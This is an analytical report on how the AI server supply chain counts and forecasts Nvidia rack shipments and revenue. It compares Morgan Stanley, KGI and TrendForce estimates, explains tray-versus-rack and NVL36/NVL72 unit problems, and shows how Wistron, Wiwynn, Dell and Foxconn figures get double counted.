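Dell's results differ from those of Taiwanese companies more in how often they appear than in how much outsiders check them. Dell marks its quarterly figures as unaudited, but US rules require an accountant to review each quarterly report and audit the annual one. Taiwan's rules are much the same, and only the monthly figures there are neither reviewed nor audited. However, the review covers the financial statements, and Dell gives its orders and backlog in press releases and on calls. Outsiders therefore examine these two numbers least, although they attract the most attention in Dell's results. AI server revenue has a firmer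 basis because it is part of the revenue in the accounts.

Dell and Supermicro have different fiscal calendars, which causes mistakes about when sales took place. Supermicro's fiscal 2027 began on 1 July 2026, according to IT之家's *Super Micro 超微电脑 2027 财年第一财季归母净利润 15.94 亿美元，同比增长 847.32%* (2026), while Dell's began at the end of January 2026. Dell's third quarter of fiscal 2027 therefore overlaps with Supermicro's first in August and September 2026. Headline labels such as "Q3 2027" refer to months in 2026.

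Supermicro's quarters match the Taiwanese companies' calendar quarters, so analysts can compare them directly. For Dell's quarter to October, analysts can simply add up the Taiwanese companies' monthly reported sales for August, September and October. Foxconn's sales for those months were NT$3,385.7 billion, 12 percent more than for July to September. If analysts used Foxconn's published third quarter instead, a reader could easily mistake the effect of that 12 percent gap for a difference between the two companies' businesses.

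## Where rack shipment figures come from and what they count

Counting racks avoids the main problems with revenue. A rack counts once regardless of how much its memory costs or whether the ODM or the customer bought the GPUs. But no manufacturer regularly publishes how many racks it ships. The available figures come from companies' remarks about growth, analysts' monthly estimates and research firms' forecasts, which don't always use the same definition of a rack.

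### Company statements

Foxconn describes growth in its AI rack shipments in words and does not give numeric forecasts, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Foxconn bullish on outlook but warns about supply chain tightness* (2026). On 12 November 2026, it predicted "high double digit growth" in these shipments for 2027. It also expects high double-digit growth from the third quarter of 2026 to the fourth, according to EconoTimes' *Foxconn Forecasts High Double-Digit Growth in 2027 AI Rack Shipments* (2026). It had used the same phrase in March about the first quarter.

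Foxconn doesn't define the phrase. If it means growth of 50 to 99 percent, a company that shipped 10,000 racks in one quarter would ship between 15,000 and 19,900 in the next. After a second quarter of such growth, it would ship between 22,500 and 39,600, so a series built from these remarks soon becomes too imprecise to use.

It is also unclear whether Foxconn's "AI racks" include cabinets of custom chips as well as NVL72s. Foxconn's shipments of custom-chip servers grew about twice as fast as its shipments of GPU servers over the year to the third quarter, so a combined growth rate would overstate the growth in Nvidia racks.

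The rack forecasts are easy to confuse with Foxconn's revenue forecasts. EconoTimes noted that the chairman, Young Liu, expects double-digit growth in 2027 in company-wide revenue, which includes iPhones. For the fourth quarter of 2026, Foxconn predicted only that AI server revenue would rise. Rubin racks cost more, so AI server revenue should grow faster than the number of racks unless more customers buy their own chips.

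Other companies disclose even less. ASUS, a Taiwanese computer brand, announced in November that it would increase its shipments of Vera Rubin racks that quarter, but gave no unit target, order count or backlog, according to EconoTimes' *ASUS Plans Q4 Shipment Ramp for NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Racks* (2026). One company's growth rate also isn't a reliable guide to the industry's, since Quanta expected to ship slightly fewer racks in the same quarter in which Foxconn expected to ship many more.

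### How analysts and research firms arrive at a number

Morgan Stanley publishes the best-known monthly estimates. Its analysts attribute their Foxconn figure to "our checks", the industry's term for conversations with suppliers, customers and others who know production plans. They also use what the companies tell investors, so the estimates are not fully independent of the companies. In December 2025 the bank lowered its forecast for that year mainly because of what Quanta had said on its results call, according to Reportify's *GB200/300 NVL72 Racks in November* (2025), which reproduces the opening of the bank's note.

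Research firms work in a similar way and sell the results. TrendForce (2025) based a March report on a survey of the supply chain, and the free preview replaces the annual number of racks with X's. SemiAnalysis, which published Patel and colleagues' study of the GB200, sells a model that estimates how many of each version the 50 largest buyers will deploy. Most readers see only the totals that journalists report, often without the definitions.

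Agreement between two forecasts is only weak evidence that either is right, because the analysts probably talk to many of the same suppliers. The analysts may also have an interest in the outcome. Morgan Stanley, for example, discloses that it seeks business from companies it covers and may have a conflict of interest.

### Morgan Stanley's monthly estimates

*GB200/300 NVL72 Racks in April 2026* (Kao, Shih and Yen, 2026) estimates that the industry produced about 8,300 racks that month. It is a bank's note to clients, but a copy circulates online. Wallstreetcn's *NVIDIA GB200/300 NVL72 rack monthly shipment statistics, expected to triple next year?* (2025) gives the bank's figure for November 2025.

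The earliest figures have a weaker source. TweakTown's *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 AI server shipments* (2025) took them from a post on X that credited an unnamed American brokerage. The figures are probably Morgan Stanley's too, because they cover the same manufacturers in the same format.

| Period | All manufacturers | Foxconn | Quanta | Wistron | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | 1,000 | – | – | – | – |
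| April 2025 | 1,500 | 1,000 | 300–400 | 150 | – |
| October 2025 | 4,300* | – | – | – | – |
| November 2025 | 5,500 | – | – | – | – |
| March 2026 | 8,600* | 3,700 | 2,100–2,200 | 1,500–1,600 | 1,100–1,300* |
| April 2026 | 8,300 | 3,700 | 2,100 | 1,300–1,400 | 1,100–1,200* |

All figures are approximate, and those with an asterisk are calculated from the bank's other numbers. For example, the bank estimated that output rose 29 percent from October to November 2025, which puts October at about 4,300. "Others" is the part of the total that the three named companies don't account for, and it includes Wiwynn. TweakTown printed Wistron's range for April 2025 as "150-150", so one end of it must be wrong.

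Monthly output grew about 5.5-fold in the year to April 2026. Foxconn's output grew 3.7-fold, which understated the industry's growth because Foxconn's share fell from two-thirds to 45 percent as production spread to more factories.

TweakTown suggested that the April 2025 figure did not include racks from Dell and Supermicro. That is doubtful, because the figure was meant to cover the whole industry and Dell buys many of its machines from the manufacturers already in the table.

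Rack shipment estimates are most useful when a company's revenue and rack output move differently. Quanta's revenue fell 6 percent from March to April 2026, and Kao and colleagues attributed this mainly to a 34 percent drop in notebook shipments. They estimated that its rack shipments had hardly changed. An analyst with only the revenue figure could have inferred that AI sales had weakened.

The same note shows how rough the numbers are. It puts Foxconn at about 3,700 racks in April but only about 10,000 for the second quarter, which would leave about 3,150 a month for May and June. Kao and colleagues didn't predict such a drop, and they had just raised their growth forecast for the quarter. Either they were cautious or the monthly and quarterly figures don't count quite the same racks.

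### Compute trays counted as racks

Kao and colleagues wrote that actual deliveries to end customers were probably lower than their totals, because the totals include Wistron's compute trays as rack-equivalents without allowing for the time needed to assemble and test the racks.

Wistron's 1,300 to 1,400 rack-equivalents in April come to about 24,000 trays at 18 trays each, or 16 percent of the industry total. Excluding them lowers the total from 8,300 to about 6,950. That is a reasonable minimum for complete racks if the rest of the estimate is right, because some of Wistron's earlier trays were surely being built into racks during April.

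How far the total overstates deliveries depends on the delay and on whether output is growing. If each tray took a month to become a delivered rack, the racks delivered in April would contain March's trays. Wistron made 1,500 to 1,600 rack-equivalents of trays in March, more than in April, so April deliveries would have been about 200 racks higher than the bank's figure. In a month when tray output rises, the same delay would make deliveries lower than the bank's figure.

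Over a year the effect is smaller. If Wistron's output grew from 1,500 rack-equivalents in one December to 2,500 in the next, a one-month delay would reduce the year's deliveries by 1,000 racks, or about 1.3 percent of the roughly 75,000 the bank expects for 2026. A longer delay would matter more. The trays also can't become racks without switch trays, power equipment and cooling parts, which may come from other suppliers.

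Rack-equivalents are better than complete racks for comparison with Nvidia's sales, because they are closer to the number of GPUs that have left the tray factories. Complete racks are a better guide to how much computing power is running.

### Cabinets with 36 GPUs

Morgan Stanley's recent chart titles give the unit as "NVL72-equivalent", which probably means two 36-GPU cabinets count as one rack. Forecasts from 2024, when many analysts expected the smaller cabinet to outsell the NVL72, usually lack this adjustment.

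If *f* is the fraction of cabinets with 36 GPUs, then

GPUs = cabinets × (72 − 36*f*).

A forecast of 65,000 cabinets corresponds to 4.7 million GPUs if all of them are NVL72s, 3.5 million if half are, and 2.3 million if none are. This uncertainty is larger than most later revisions to the forecasts.

Expectations about the mix of NVL36 and NVL72 racks changed within months. In 2024, TrendForce predicted that the NVL36 would arrive first because the NVL72 was so complex, according to a summary that TheLostSwede posted on the hardware site TechPowerUp. By December, the firm expected the NVL72 to make up as much as 80 percent of deployments in 2025, and its *GB200 Rack Supply Chain Requires Further Optimization* (2024) explains why. If 80 percent of cabinets are NVL72s and the rest are NVL36s, the average cabinet holds about 65 GPUs, so assuming 72 per cabinet overstates the total by 11 percent.

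The problem continued after 2024. Zuhair's *NVIDIA Could Sell Compute Power Worth a Whopping 70,000 GB200 AI Servers* cited a JPMorgan estimate that annual demand could reach 50,000 to 60,000 racks. The estimate included both rack sizes but did not say how many of each, so it could mean anywhere from 1.8 million to 4.3 million GPUs.

### Forecasts for 2025

In mid-2024 Morgan Stanley expected 60,000 to 70,000 GB200 cabinets in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and partners could charge up to $3 million per Blackwell server* repeated this forecast from Taiwan's United Daily News and listed both the NVL36 and the NVL72 among the products. The forecast seems to have been about demand, since TweakTown reported that demand would rise to this level if the NVL36 became the best-selling version.

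News sites soon dropped that condition. LongPort's *Only the GB200 AI server business generates $210 billion in annual revenue* presented 60,000 to 70,000 as Nvidia's annual shipment volume, and TrendForce's *GB200 AI Servers Generate USD 210 Billion Annual Revenue* (2024) gave the same range as the number Nvidia was expected to ship. Both said that buyers preferred the smaller version.

The $210 billion in those headlines doesn't fit that preference, because it combines the high cabinet count that came from assuming small cabinets with the high price of large ones. It is 70,000 cabinets multiplied by $3 million, the price of an NVL72. At $2 million each, the approximate price of an NVL36, 60,000 cabinets would bring in $120 billion.

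In January 2025 unnamed analysts halved their forecasts for the year, from between 50,000 and 80,000 NVL72 cabinets to between 25,000 and 35,000. Tom's Hardware's *Analysts halve Nvidia Blackwell cabinet shipment forecasts for 2025*, which took the numbers from DIGITIMES, found no stated reason for the change. It added that the cut applied only to machines with Nvidia's own Arm CPUs, not to Blackwell servers with x86 chips. A customer who switched from an NVL72 to nine HGX servers would have reduced the rack forecast without buying fewer GPUs.

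Morgan Stanley published another cut within weeks. According to a machine-translated news report on the forum SemiWiki, the bank lowered its forecast from 30,000–35,000 NVL72 racks to 20,000–25,000 and thought fewer than 20,000 were possible. The bank cited slower growth in Microsoft's capital spending and the company's comments about more efficient AI models. It estimated the effect on suppliers at $30 billion to $35 billion, which is consistent with 10,000 fewer racks at a little over $3 million each.

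That cut started from a forecast of 30,000 to 35,000 racks, exactly half the 60,000 to 70,000 forecast in mid-2024. The difference may be mostly a change of unit, from cabinets of 36 GPUs to NVL72s, which hold 72. The earlier forecast included some NVL72s, so the expected number of GPUs probably fell too, but by much less than half.

GuruFocus' *NVIDIA (NVDA) Faces GB200 Shipment Downgrade Amid Cloud Computing Cycle Concerns* (2025) described the same cut as a reduction in "GB200 chips". In Nvidia's usage, a GB200 chip combines two GPUs and a CPU, and an NVL72 rack contains 36 of these chips. A reader who took the article literally would conclude that Nvidia's partners would ship fewer than 1,000 racks that whole year.

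By October 2025, most of the year's output was known or under construction, and the forecasts had moved closer together. KGI (2025) expected 23,000 to 25,000 racks. Morgan Stanley expected 28,000 in November and 27,300 in December, and by May 2026 its estimate for the completed year was about 29,000. The table converts the forecasts into GPUs, and the range for the first two covers every possible mix of cabinets. TweakTown reported the first forecast, of 40,000 units, in 2024.

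| Date | Source of forecast | Racks in 2025 | Unit | GPUs (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Not named by TweakTown | 40,000 | NVL36 and NVL72 | 1.4–2.9 |
| Mid-2024 | Morgan Stanley | 60,000–70,000 | NVL36 and NVL72 | 2.2–5.0 |
| Before January 2025 | Analysts quoted by DIGITIMES | 50,000–80,000 | NVL72 | 3.6–5.8 |
| January 2025 | Analysts quoted by DIGITIMES | 25,000–35,000 | NVL72 | 1.8–2.5 |
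| Before February 2025 | Morgan Stanley | 30,000–35,000 | NVL72 | 2.2–2.5 |
| February 2025 | Morgan Stanley | 20,000–25,000 | NVL72 | 1.4–1.8 |
| October 2025 | KGI | 23,000–25,000 | GB200 and GB300 racks | 1.7–1.8 |
| December 2025 | Morgan Stanley | 27,300 | NVL72-equivalents | 2.0 |
| May 2026 | Morgan Stanley | 29,000 | NVL72-equivalents | 2.1 |

Morgan Stanley's forecast was closer to the bank's final estimate before the February cut than after it. That estimate, 29,000 racks, is 3 percent below the bottom of the old range and 16 percent above the top of the new one. Production started slowly in 2025 for reasons related to delays in testing and delivery. The first four months produced only about 2,500 racks, less than a tenth of the year's total, and the bank seems to have underestimated how quickly production would recover.

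Analysts still disagree about how many racks shipped in 2025. KGI's *Robust training & agentic AI demand to drive power, thermal, & optical spec upgrades* (2026) puts the year at 25,000 racks, 4,000 fewer than Morgan Stanley's estimate. The gap was already visible in the autumn, when Morgan Stanley's estimates for October and November added up to about 9,800 racks, while KGI had forecast 11,000 to 13,000 for the whole quarter. For both to be right, output would have had to fall from an average of about 4,900 racks a month in October and November to between 1,200 and 3,200 in December.

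Differences in what Morgan Stanley and KGI count could explain the gap. If Wistron's trays made up 16 percent of Morgan Stanley's total for 2025, as they did in April 2026, leaving them out would reduce that total to about 24,400. But this explanation is a guess, because KGI names Wistron among the main assemblers and doesn't explain how it counts trays. It is just as possible that the two disagree about how many racks the factories made.

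### What 29,000 racks contain

At 72 GPU packages per rack and two dies per package, 29,000 racks hold about 2.1 million packages and 4.2 million dies. KGI's 25,000 racks would hold 1.8 million packages and 3.6 million dies. Morgan Stanley's figure includes the GPUs in Wistron's trays, some of which were not yet in a complete rack at the end of December.

### Forecasts for 2026

Forecasts for 2026 rack shipments rose as factories got better at building racks. In December 2025, Morgan Stanley raised its forecast from 60,000–70,000 racks to 70,000–80,000, which Wallstreetcn attributed to confidence in the supply chain's capacity. The bank kept that range in May and July. SETN's *GB系列機櫃全年出8萬台！鴻海、廣達、緯創目標價出爐 這檔最受青睞* reported the July forecast, which explicitly covers GB200 and GB300 racks.

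KGI also raised its forecast, from 55,000–60,000 racks to 65,000–70,000. Its figures include Rubin racks as well, so they are further from Morgan Stanley's than they look. KGI expected 5,000 to 10,000 Rubin racks by the end of the year, which leaves 55,000 to 65,000 GB200 and GB300 racks. For GB200 and GB300 racks alone, the two forecasts don't overlap, and their midpoints are 15,000 racks apart, or about 1.1 million GPUs.

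Zuhair (2025), in *NVIDIA's 'Blackwell Ultra' GB300 AI Servers to Lead the AI Infrastructure Race*, gave a figure of up to 60,000 GB300 racks for 2026 and attributed to United Daily News a forecast that GB300 shipments would grow by 129 percent. Together, these figures would mean that manufacturers shipped about 26,000 GB300 racks in 2025. That is nearly equal to the whole industry's combined output of GB200 and GB300 racks that year, although the GB300 only reached volume production late in the year. The growth rate probably compares GB300 racks in 2026 with racks of both kinds in 2025.

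| Date | Source of forecast | Racks in 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | KGI | 55,000–60,000 | GB200, GB300 and VR200 |
| November 2025 | Morgan Stanley | 60,000–70,000 | Apparently GB200 and GB300 |
| December 2025 | Morgan Stanley | 70,000–80,000 | Apparently GB200 and GB300 |
| Late 2025 | Not named by Zuhair | Up to 60,000 | GB300 |
| July 2026 | KGI | 65,000–70,000 | GB200, GB300 and VR200 |
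| July 2026 | Morgan Stanley | 70,000–80,000 | GB200 and GB300 |

Morgan Stanley's annual range is hard to reconcile with its monthly estimates. At April's rate, output from April to December would be about 75,000 racks. The growth rates in the bank's May note imply that Foxconn and Wistron made about 12,500 in the first quarter, which brings the total to more than 87,000 before counting Quanta and the smaller manufacturers. For the year's total to fall within the bank's range, monthly output of these racks had to drop well below April's level.

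The move to Rubin could cause such a fall. If the factories replaced GB300s with VR200s late in the year, the GB count would drop while the number of GPUs they shipped stayed the same or grew. But KGI expected no more than 10,000 Rubin racks in 2026, too few to explain all of the difference. The bank may also have left its range alone out of caution. The same 70,000 to 80,000 in December, May and July therefore doesn't amount to three separate confirmations.

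Forecasts of "AI racks" are even harder to compare. TrendForce expected the GB300 to make up 70 to 80 percent of AI server rack shipments in 2026 (Kao, 2026, *Nvidia Corp’s GB300 platform to lead AI servers for this year*, Taipei Times). KGI expects Amazon to receive 40,000 to 50,000 racks of its Trainium 3 chips that year. Even with KGI's highest figure for Nvidia's GB racks and its lowest for Amazon's, the GB300's share couldn't exceed about 60 percent. TrendForce must either leave out most custom-chip racks or expect far fewer of them than KGI does.

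KGI also forecasts more than 70,000 racks of Google's latest TPU, but doesn't make clear for which year. Adding all these racks together would be nearly meaningless as a count of accelerators, because the number of chips per rack varies by design. AMD's Helios rack is also twice as wide as a normal one, so even a count of racks has to specify whether it counts as one or two.

Foxconn's forecast of "high double digit" growth in its own rack shipments in 2027 is consistent with TrendForce's forecast that NVL72 shipments will grow by more than 50 percent. KGI expects 60,000 to 70,000 Rubin racks in 2027. If shipments grow at TrendForce's rate from KGI's 2026 total, the industry would ship at least 97,500 NVL72s in 2027, of which at least 27,500 would be GB300s. TrendForce also expects demand for the GB300 to stay strong through the first half of the year.

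### Who buys the racks

TrendForce estimates that the five largest North American cloud companies will buy about 60 percent of rack-scale systems in 2026, down from about 70 percent in 2025. Its release *NVIDIA’s AI Rack Transition Accelerates* (2026) attributes the decline mainly to growing demand from CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, and from Tesla, which TrendForce groups with xAI and SpaceX. The release doesn't name the five cloud companies, but they are probably Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle.

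A smaller share doesn't mean fewer racks. Applying the percentages to Morgan Stanley's totals gives a rough idea of the numbers.

| Buyers | 2025 | 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five largest cloud companies | 20,300 | 42,000–48,000 | 2.1–2.4 times |
| All others | 8,700 | 28,000–32,000 | 3.2–3.7 times |

These counts apply TrendForce's shares to another firm's totals, and the two firms may define a rack differently. But KGI's totals give almost the same growth, so the conclusion that smaller buyers' purchases are growing faster depends only on TrendForce's shares being about right. If the five companies' share for 2026 were 65 percent instead of 60, purchases by everyone else would still roughly triple.

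The share also depends on who counts as a buyer. KGI lists Dell, Oracle and Microsoft as major customers for Nvidia's racks, but Dell resells its racks to others, including smaller cloud companies. An analyst could assign those racks to Dell, as the first buyer, or to the companies that run them. The company that runs a rack may also rent it to someone else. If CoreWeave rents its racks to one of the five large cloud companies, TrendForce's figures understate how much of the new computing power those five control.

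Older estimates of who bought AI servers aren't comparable with the 70 percent figure for 2025, because they cover all high-end AI servers, not only racks. In 2024 TrendForce estimated that large cloud companies had accounted for about 65 percent of demand for high-end AI servers in 2023, and its forecast implied 50 percent for 2024. Many of those servers were machines with eight GPUs that smaller companies could install in an ordinary data center. Racks that need liquid cooling and more than 120 kilowatts were always likely to go to the largest companies first.

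## How the same accelerator gets counted more than once

Three companies can book revenue from the same GPU. Suppose Nvidia sells Wistron the boards for one GB300 rack. Wistron builds them into 18 compute trays and sells the trays to Dell, which adds the other parts and sells the finished rack to CoreWeave. The example uses real trading partners, since KGI (2025) named Dell as the main customer for Wistron's GB200 trays, and Dell has announced GB300 deliveries to CoreWeave. The table follows the rack's 72 GPUs, using Morgan Stanley's estimates of part costs.

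| Sale | Seller | Revenue | GPUs in the sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia | $3.03 million | 72 |
| 18 compute trays | Wistron | About $3.6 million | 72 |
| Finished rack | Dell | About $4.4 million | 72 |
| **Sum** | | **About $11.0 million** | **216** |

Nvidia's $3.03 million covers the GPUs, CPUs and networking chips. About $65,000 of it is for switch chips, which go into the switch trays, not the compute trays. Wistron's price is the $3.99 million ODM price minus the price of the parts that sit elsewhere in the rack. It could be from $3.4 million to $3.8 million, because the bank's "other" category doesn't separate those parts from the ones in the compute trays. Dell's price assumes the same 10 percent markup as before.

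CoreWeave paid $4.4 million, which already includes what Wistron and Nvidia received. Adding the three companies' revenues gives 2.5 times what CoreWeave paid. An analyst who divided that sum by the ODM price of a rack would count about 199 GPUs instead of 72.

The GPUs in a rack are usually sold at most three times, and in many racks fewer. If Dell buys the chips and pays Wistron only to build the trays, a form of consignment, Wistron's revenue doesn't include the GPUs. If an ODM sells directly to a cloud company, no server brand books a third sale. The buyer's capital spending also records the rack, but as a purchase, so it doesn't belong in the sales total.

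Wistron's revenue can also count the same board twice, since it makes both boards for Nvidia and trays. KGI (2026) expected Wistron's sales of AI server components, including these boards, to exceed NT$100 billion in 2026. Some of the boards return to Wistron to be built into trays, and others probably end up in racks that Quanta builds. An analyst who treated the NT$100 billion as sales of complete GB300 racks would add about 780 racks, or 56,000 GPUs, that already appear in a manufacturer's tray sales.

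### Subsidiaries listed beside their parents

Wistron owns only 35.27 percent of Wiwynn but controls it, according to Wiwynn's *Consolidated Financial Statements* (2026) for the first half of the year. Accounting rules require a parent company to include the revenue of the companies it controls, so Wistron's group revenue includes all of Wiwynn's sales to customers outside the group, not just 35 percent.

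News comparisons often list Wistron and Wiwynn as if they were separate. 黃 compared five manufacturers in November and concluded that Wistron had overtaken Quanta in third-quarter revenue and was growing faster. Both statements are true of the Wistron group, which includes Wiwynn. The table shows Wiwynn separately from the rest of the group, in billions of New Taiwan dollars.

| | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 | Growth |
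|---|---|---|---|
| Quanta | 1,036.6 | 1,115.5 | 7.6% |
| Wistron, as published | 895.4 | 1,149.1 | 28.3% |
| Wiwynn, as published | 278.2 | 434.6 | 56.2% |
| Wistron without Wiwynn | 617.3 | 714.5 | 15.7% |
| Sum of the three published figures | 2,210.2 | 2,699.3 | 22.1% |
| Sum with Wiwynn counted once | 1,932.0 | 2,264.6 | 17.2% |

Adding the published figures overstates third-quarter revenue by 19 percent. It also overstates growth, because Wiwynn, the company counted twice, grew fastest. Without Wiwynn, Wistron's revenue was well below Quanta's. Wiwynn accounted for more than 60 percent of the group's revenue increase from the second quarter to the third.

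Subtracting Wiwynn's revenue from Wistron's is slightly inaccurate because the two trade with each other. In the second quarter, Wiwynn sold NT$1.2 billion of goods to other companies related to Wistron. If those companies belong to the group, Wistron's consolidated revenue already excludes those sales, so the subtraction removes them a second time. The error is at most 0.2 percent of the remainder.

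Trade in the other direction is much larger. Wiwynn bought NT$34.7 billion of goods from Wistron that quarter, twice as much as a year earlier. Consolidation removes these sales from group revenue too, but an analyst who added Wistron's parent-only revenue to Wiwynn's would count those goods twice.

The AI share of revenue needs the same care. Focus Taiwan cites company figures that put "AI infrastructure" at 71 percent of Wistron's revenue for 2025 and 79 percent for January to March 2026. Morgan Stanley puts the AI share at only 27 percent for 2025 and 35 percent for 2026, but it seems to have left out Wiwynn. Its 27 percent comes to about NT$590 billion of Wistron's NT$2,186 billion. The bank also estimates that AI made up 48 percent of Wiwynn's 2025 revenue, which the *Consolidated Financial Statements* for that year put at NT$950.7 billion, so Wiwynn's AI sales would be about NT$456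 billion. If the NT$590 billion included those sales, Wistron's other factories would have sold only NT$134 billion of AI servers, enough for about 1,200 racks' worth of trays, whereas KGI's forecasts imply that they made several thousand.

Counting both companies' AI servers brings the group's share for 2025 to about 48 percent. Wistron's own figure of 71 percent probably includes ordinary servers, since KGI expected servers of all kinds to make up 85 percent of Wistron's sales in 2026. An analyst should therefore add Wiwynn's AI revenue separately when using Morgan Stanley's share for Wistron, but not when using Wistron's own figure.

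**Foxconn** has the same structure. Its consolidated revenue includes Foxconn Industrial Internet, which is listed in Shanghai and publishes its own accounts in yuan, and Ingrasys, which makes servers and racks. When Foxconn Industrial Internet reports higher AI server sales and Foxconn reports growth in its cloud and networking group, both are largely counting the same machines. This overlap is easier to miss than Wistron's because the names and currencies differ.

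### Trays counted again as racks

Even a count of units can include the same accelerator twice. Kao and colleagues count Wistron's trays as rack-equivalents when Wistron ships them. If an analyst adds the racks that Dell builds from those trays, 72 GPUs are counted as 144. The bank's list excludes Dell because it includes only manufacturers, not brands, but GPUs could still be counted twice if one manufacturer on the list finished a rack with trays from another.

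Wiwynn is the obvious candidate for double counting, because the bank lists it separately from Wistron, its parent. stock-llm-wiki's *VR200 Vera Rubin NVL72 機櫃 BOM 全拆解與 ODM 供應鏈格局* (2026), a personal site's summary of SemiAnalysis's research, describes Wiwynn as mainly a supplier of finished racks, not a maker of trays on automated lines. Wiwynn could be buying trays from Wistron.

The related-party note gives an upper limit on how many racks this could involve. Wiwynn's NT$34.7 billion of purchases from Wistron in the second quarter would have bought the trays for about 300 GB300 racks, roughly 1 percent of the industry's output. If a cloud company owned the GPUs, the trays would have cost much less, and the same money could have bought trays for about 1,000 racks. The real number is probably far lower in either case, since Wiwynn also makes ordinary servers and KGI associates its AI business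 mainly with Amazon's custom chips.

Units and revenue aren't always double-counted together. Morgan Stanley values the final assembly and testing of a GB300 rack at $22,400. A company that did only this work, on trays its customer owned, would add about half a percent of the rack's price to total revenue, but its shipment count would still rise by a whole rack.

Far more companies can assemble Rubin racks than have automated production of its trays, so more trays will probably pass from Foxconn, Quanta or Wistron to a smaller assembler. Adding up every company's "rack shipments" will then produce more duplicates than it did for Blackwell, even if nobody changes how they count.

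Counting only the best-known companies leads to an undercount. KGI estimates that Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron meet 80 to 90 percent of demand for Nvidia's racks, so their combined total has to be raised by 11 to 25 percent to include all suppliers.

Morgan Stanley expects AI to bring in a larger share of revenue at the missing companies in 2026. It forecasts 22 percent at Pegatron, another Taiwanese manufacturer, and 8 percent at Compal, up from less than 3 percent at each in 2025. Han, a reporter for DIGITIMES, wrote that Pegatron planned to start shipping GB300 products in the third quarter of 2026.

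Compal's contribution is probably still small. Its October revenue was NT$87.2 billion, and 8 percent of that would pay for about 55 GB300 racks. But several such companies together could account for thousands of racks a year.

### Who supplies whom

Removing duplicates requires knowing which companies sell to each other, and very little of this information is public. Wiwynn discloses an amount in its related-party note only because Wistron controls the company. Wistron and Dell are independent, so neither has to publish such a note about their trade. International accounting standards require a company to disclose revenue from any customer that provides at least 10 percent of the total, but the company can withhold the customer's name.

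Most of the known links come from brokers and the trade press:

- **Wistron and Dell.** Besides KGI's account of the GB200 trays, Morgan Stanley's Dell analyst treated a higher forecast for Wistron's racks as good news for Dell's AI orders, backlog and revenue, according to TipRanks' *Wistron has positive read to Dell AI server momentum, says Morgan Stanley*.
- **Wistron and its newer customers.** DIGITIMES's *Wistron rumored to win Oracle AI server order as new customers expand* names Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) and Lenovo as new AI server customers and describes the Oracle order as reported, not confirmed. Lee (2026), in *Wistron sees AI server growth accelerate in August*, expected orders from all three to add to Wistron's sales in the fourth quarter.
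- **Compal and Dell.** Lee and Chen, in *Dell turns to Taiwan's Compal for AI server production in supply shift*, reported that Compal had won orders to make AI servers for Dell from 2026.

Whether a sale gets counted twice depends on the type of customer. HPE and Lenovo sell the machines Wistron makes for them under their own brands, so those machines appear again in their revenue. Oracle runs its own data centers, so a rack it buys from Wistron appears only once among the server makers' sales.

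Revenue growth offers some indirect evidence of how much Wistron sells to Dell. *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Surpasses $122 Billion in the First Quarter* (Seminara and Fernandez, 2026), a release from the market research firm IDC, puts Dell's first-quarter server revenue at $20.3 billion, up $14.4 billion from a year earlier. Wistron's revenue for the same quarter rose 144 percent to NT$846.3 billion, according to TVBS's *Taiwan’s AI Server Makers Shatter Q1 Records* (2026). Excluding Wiwynn, Wistron's revenue rose by about $12.3 billion. The increases are close enough to suggest that both include many of the same machines, but Wistron's also includes notebooks and sales to other customers.

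Forecasts for 2026 don't show how many of Dell's racks use Wistron's trays. KGI expected Wistron to ship 15,000 racks' worth of trays during the year. Dell forecast $78 billion in AI server revenue for its fiscal 2027, which runs a month later than the calendar year. That equals the price of about 17,800 GB300 racks at $4.4 million each, but Dell also sells other AI servers, and Rubin racks cost more, so it probably needs far fewer racks. Wistron could therefore be supplying nearly all of Dell's racks, or half of them while sending the remaining trays to other customers.

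The only flow with a published amount is Wiwynn's purchases from Wistron and its related companies. These came to NT$36.4 billion in the second quarter, about 6 percent of what the rest of the Wistron group sold to outsiders. Public accounts don't show how much of those outside sales went to brands.

### A procedure for removing duplicates

An analyst can avoid most duplicates without knowing every customer, by counting each machine at only one point in production.

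1. Choose one stage of assembly. The compute tray (L10) is the best choice for a count of GPUs in NVL72 racks, because every GPU passes through one and only a few companies make most of the trays.
2. Count each company only for its work at that stage. Leave out boards, and leave out racks built from another company's trays.
3. Remove subsidiaries whose parent's figure already includes them, and any trays that one company on the list bought from another.
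4. Add an estimate for the companies left out.

A total in dollars, by contrast, works better if it counts sales to the final customer. IDC's tracker seems to do this. It lists each brand's revenue and puts manufacturers' sales in a separate category, "ODM Direct", which presumably excludes machines the manufacturers make for brands. The categories add up to 100 percent of the market.

Seminara and Fernandez found that ODM Direct's share of server revenue fell from 64 to 50 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while Dell's rose from 6 to 17 percent. Because Dell buys many machines from ODMs, the overlap between brands' and manufacturers' revenue has probably grown. Adding the two groups' revenue therefore overstates both total revenue and its growth.

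The second quarter of 2026 is convenient for testing the tray method because in May Kao and colleagues forecast output for all three main manufacturers. The Foxconn and Quanta forecasts are for finished racks, so using them at the tray stage assumes that both companies fill their racks with their own trays. Dell's entry is the AI revenue it reported for May to July, $16.4 billion, divided by $4.4 million a rack.

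| Company | Racks before correction | Correction | Racks after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foxconn, including its subsidiaries | 10,000 | None | 10,000 |
| Quanta | 7,000 | None | 7,000 |
| Wistron | 4,200 | None, already counted in trays | 4,200 |
| Dell | 3,700 | Remove, since it buys trays | 0 |
| Wiwynn and other companies | Not counted | Add 10–20% of the industry total | 2,400–5,300 |
| **Total** | **24,900** | | **23,600–26,500** |

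The corrected total is equivalent to 1.7 million to 1.9 million GPUs. The range comes from KGI's estimate that the three manufacturers cover 80 to 90 percent of demand. Morgan Stanley's figures for April are consistent with that estimate, since they leave about 14 percent for other manufacturers. At that share, the total would be about 24,700 racks.

The uncorrected total falls inside the corrected range only because counting Dell adds about as many racks as leaving out the smaller manufacturers removes. These two errors may not stay equal. Dell's AI revenue was a third higher in the following quarter, and the smaller manufacturers won't necessarily grow at the same rate.

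Removing all of Dell's racks is correct only if the rest of the table counts the trays used in them. Trays made by Wistron are counted in its own row, and any made by Compal belong in the estimate for other companies. That estimate may also contain duplicates, because some smaller companies may build racks with trays from Wistron. In the extreme case where all of them did, the correct total would be 21,200 racks.

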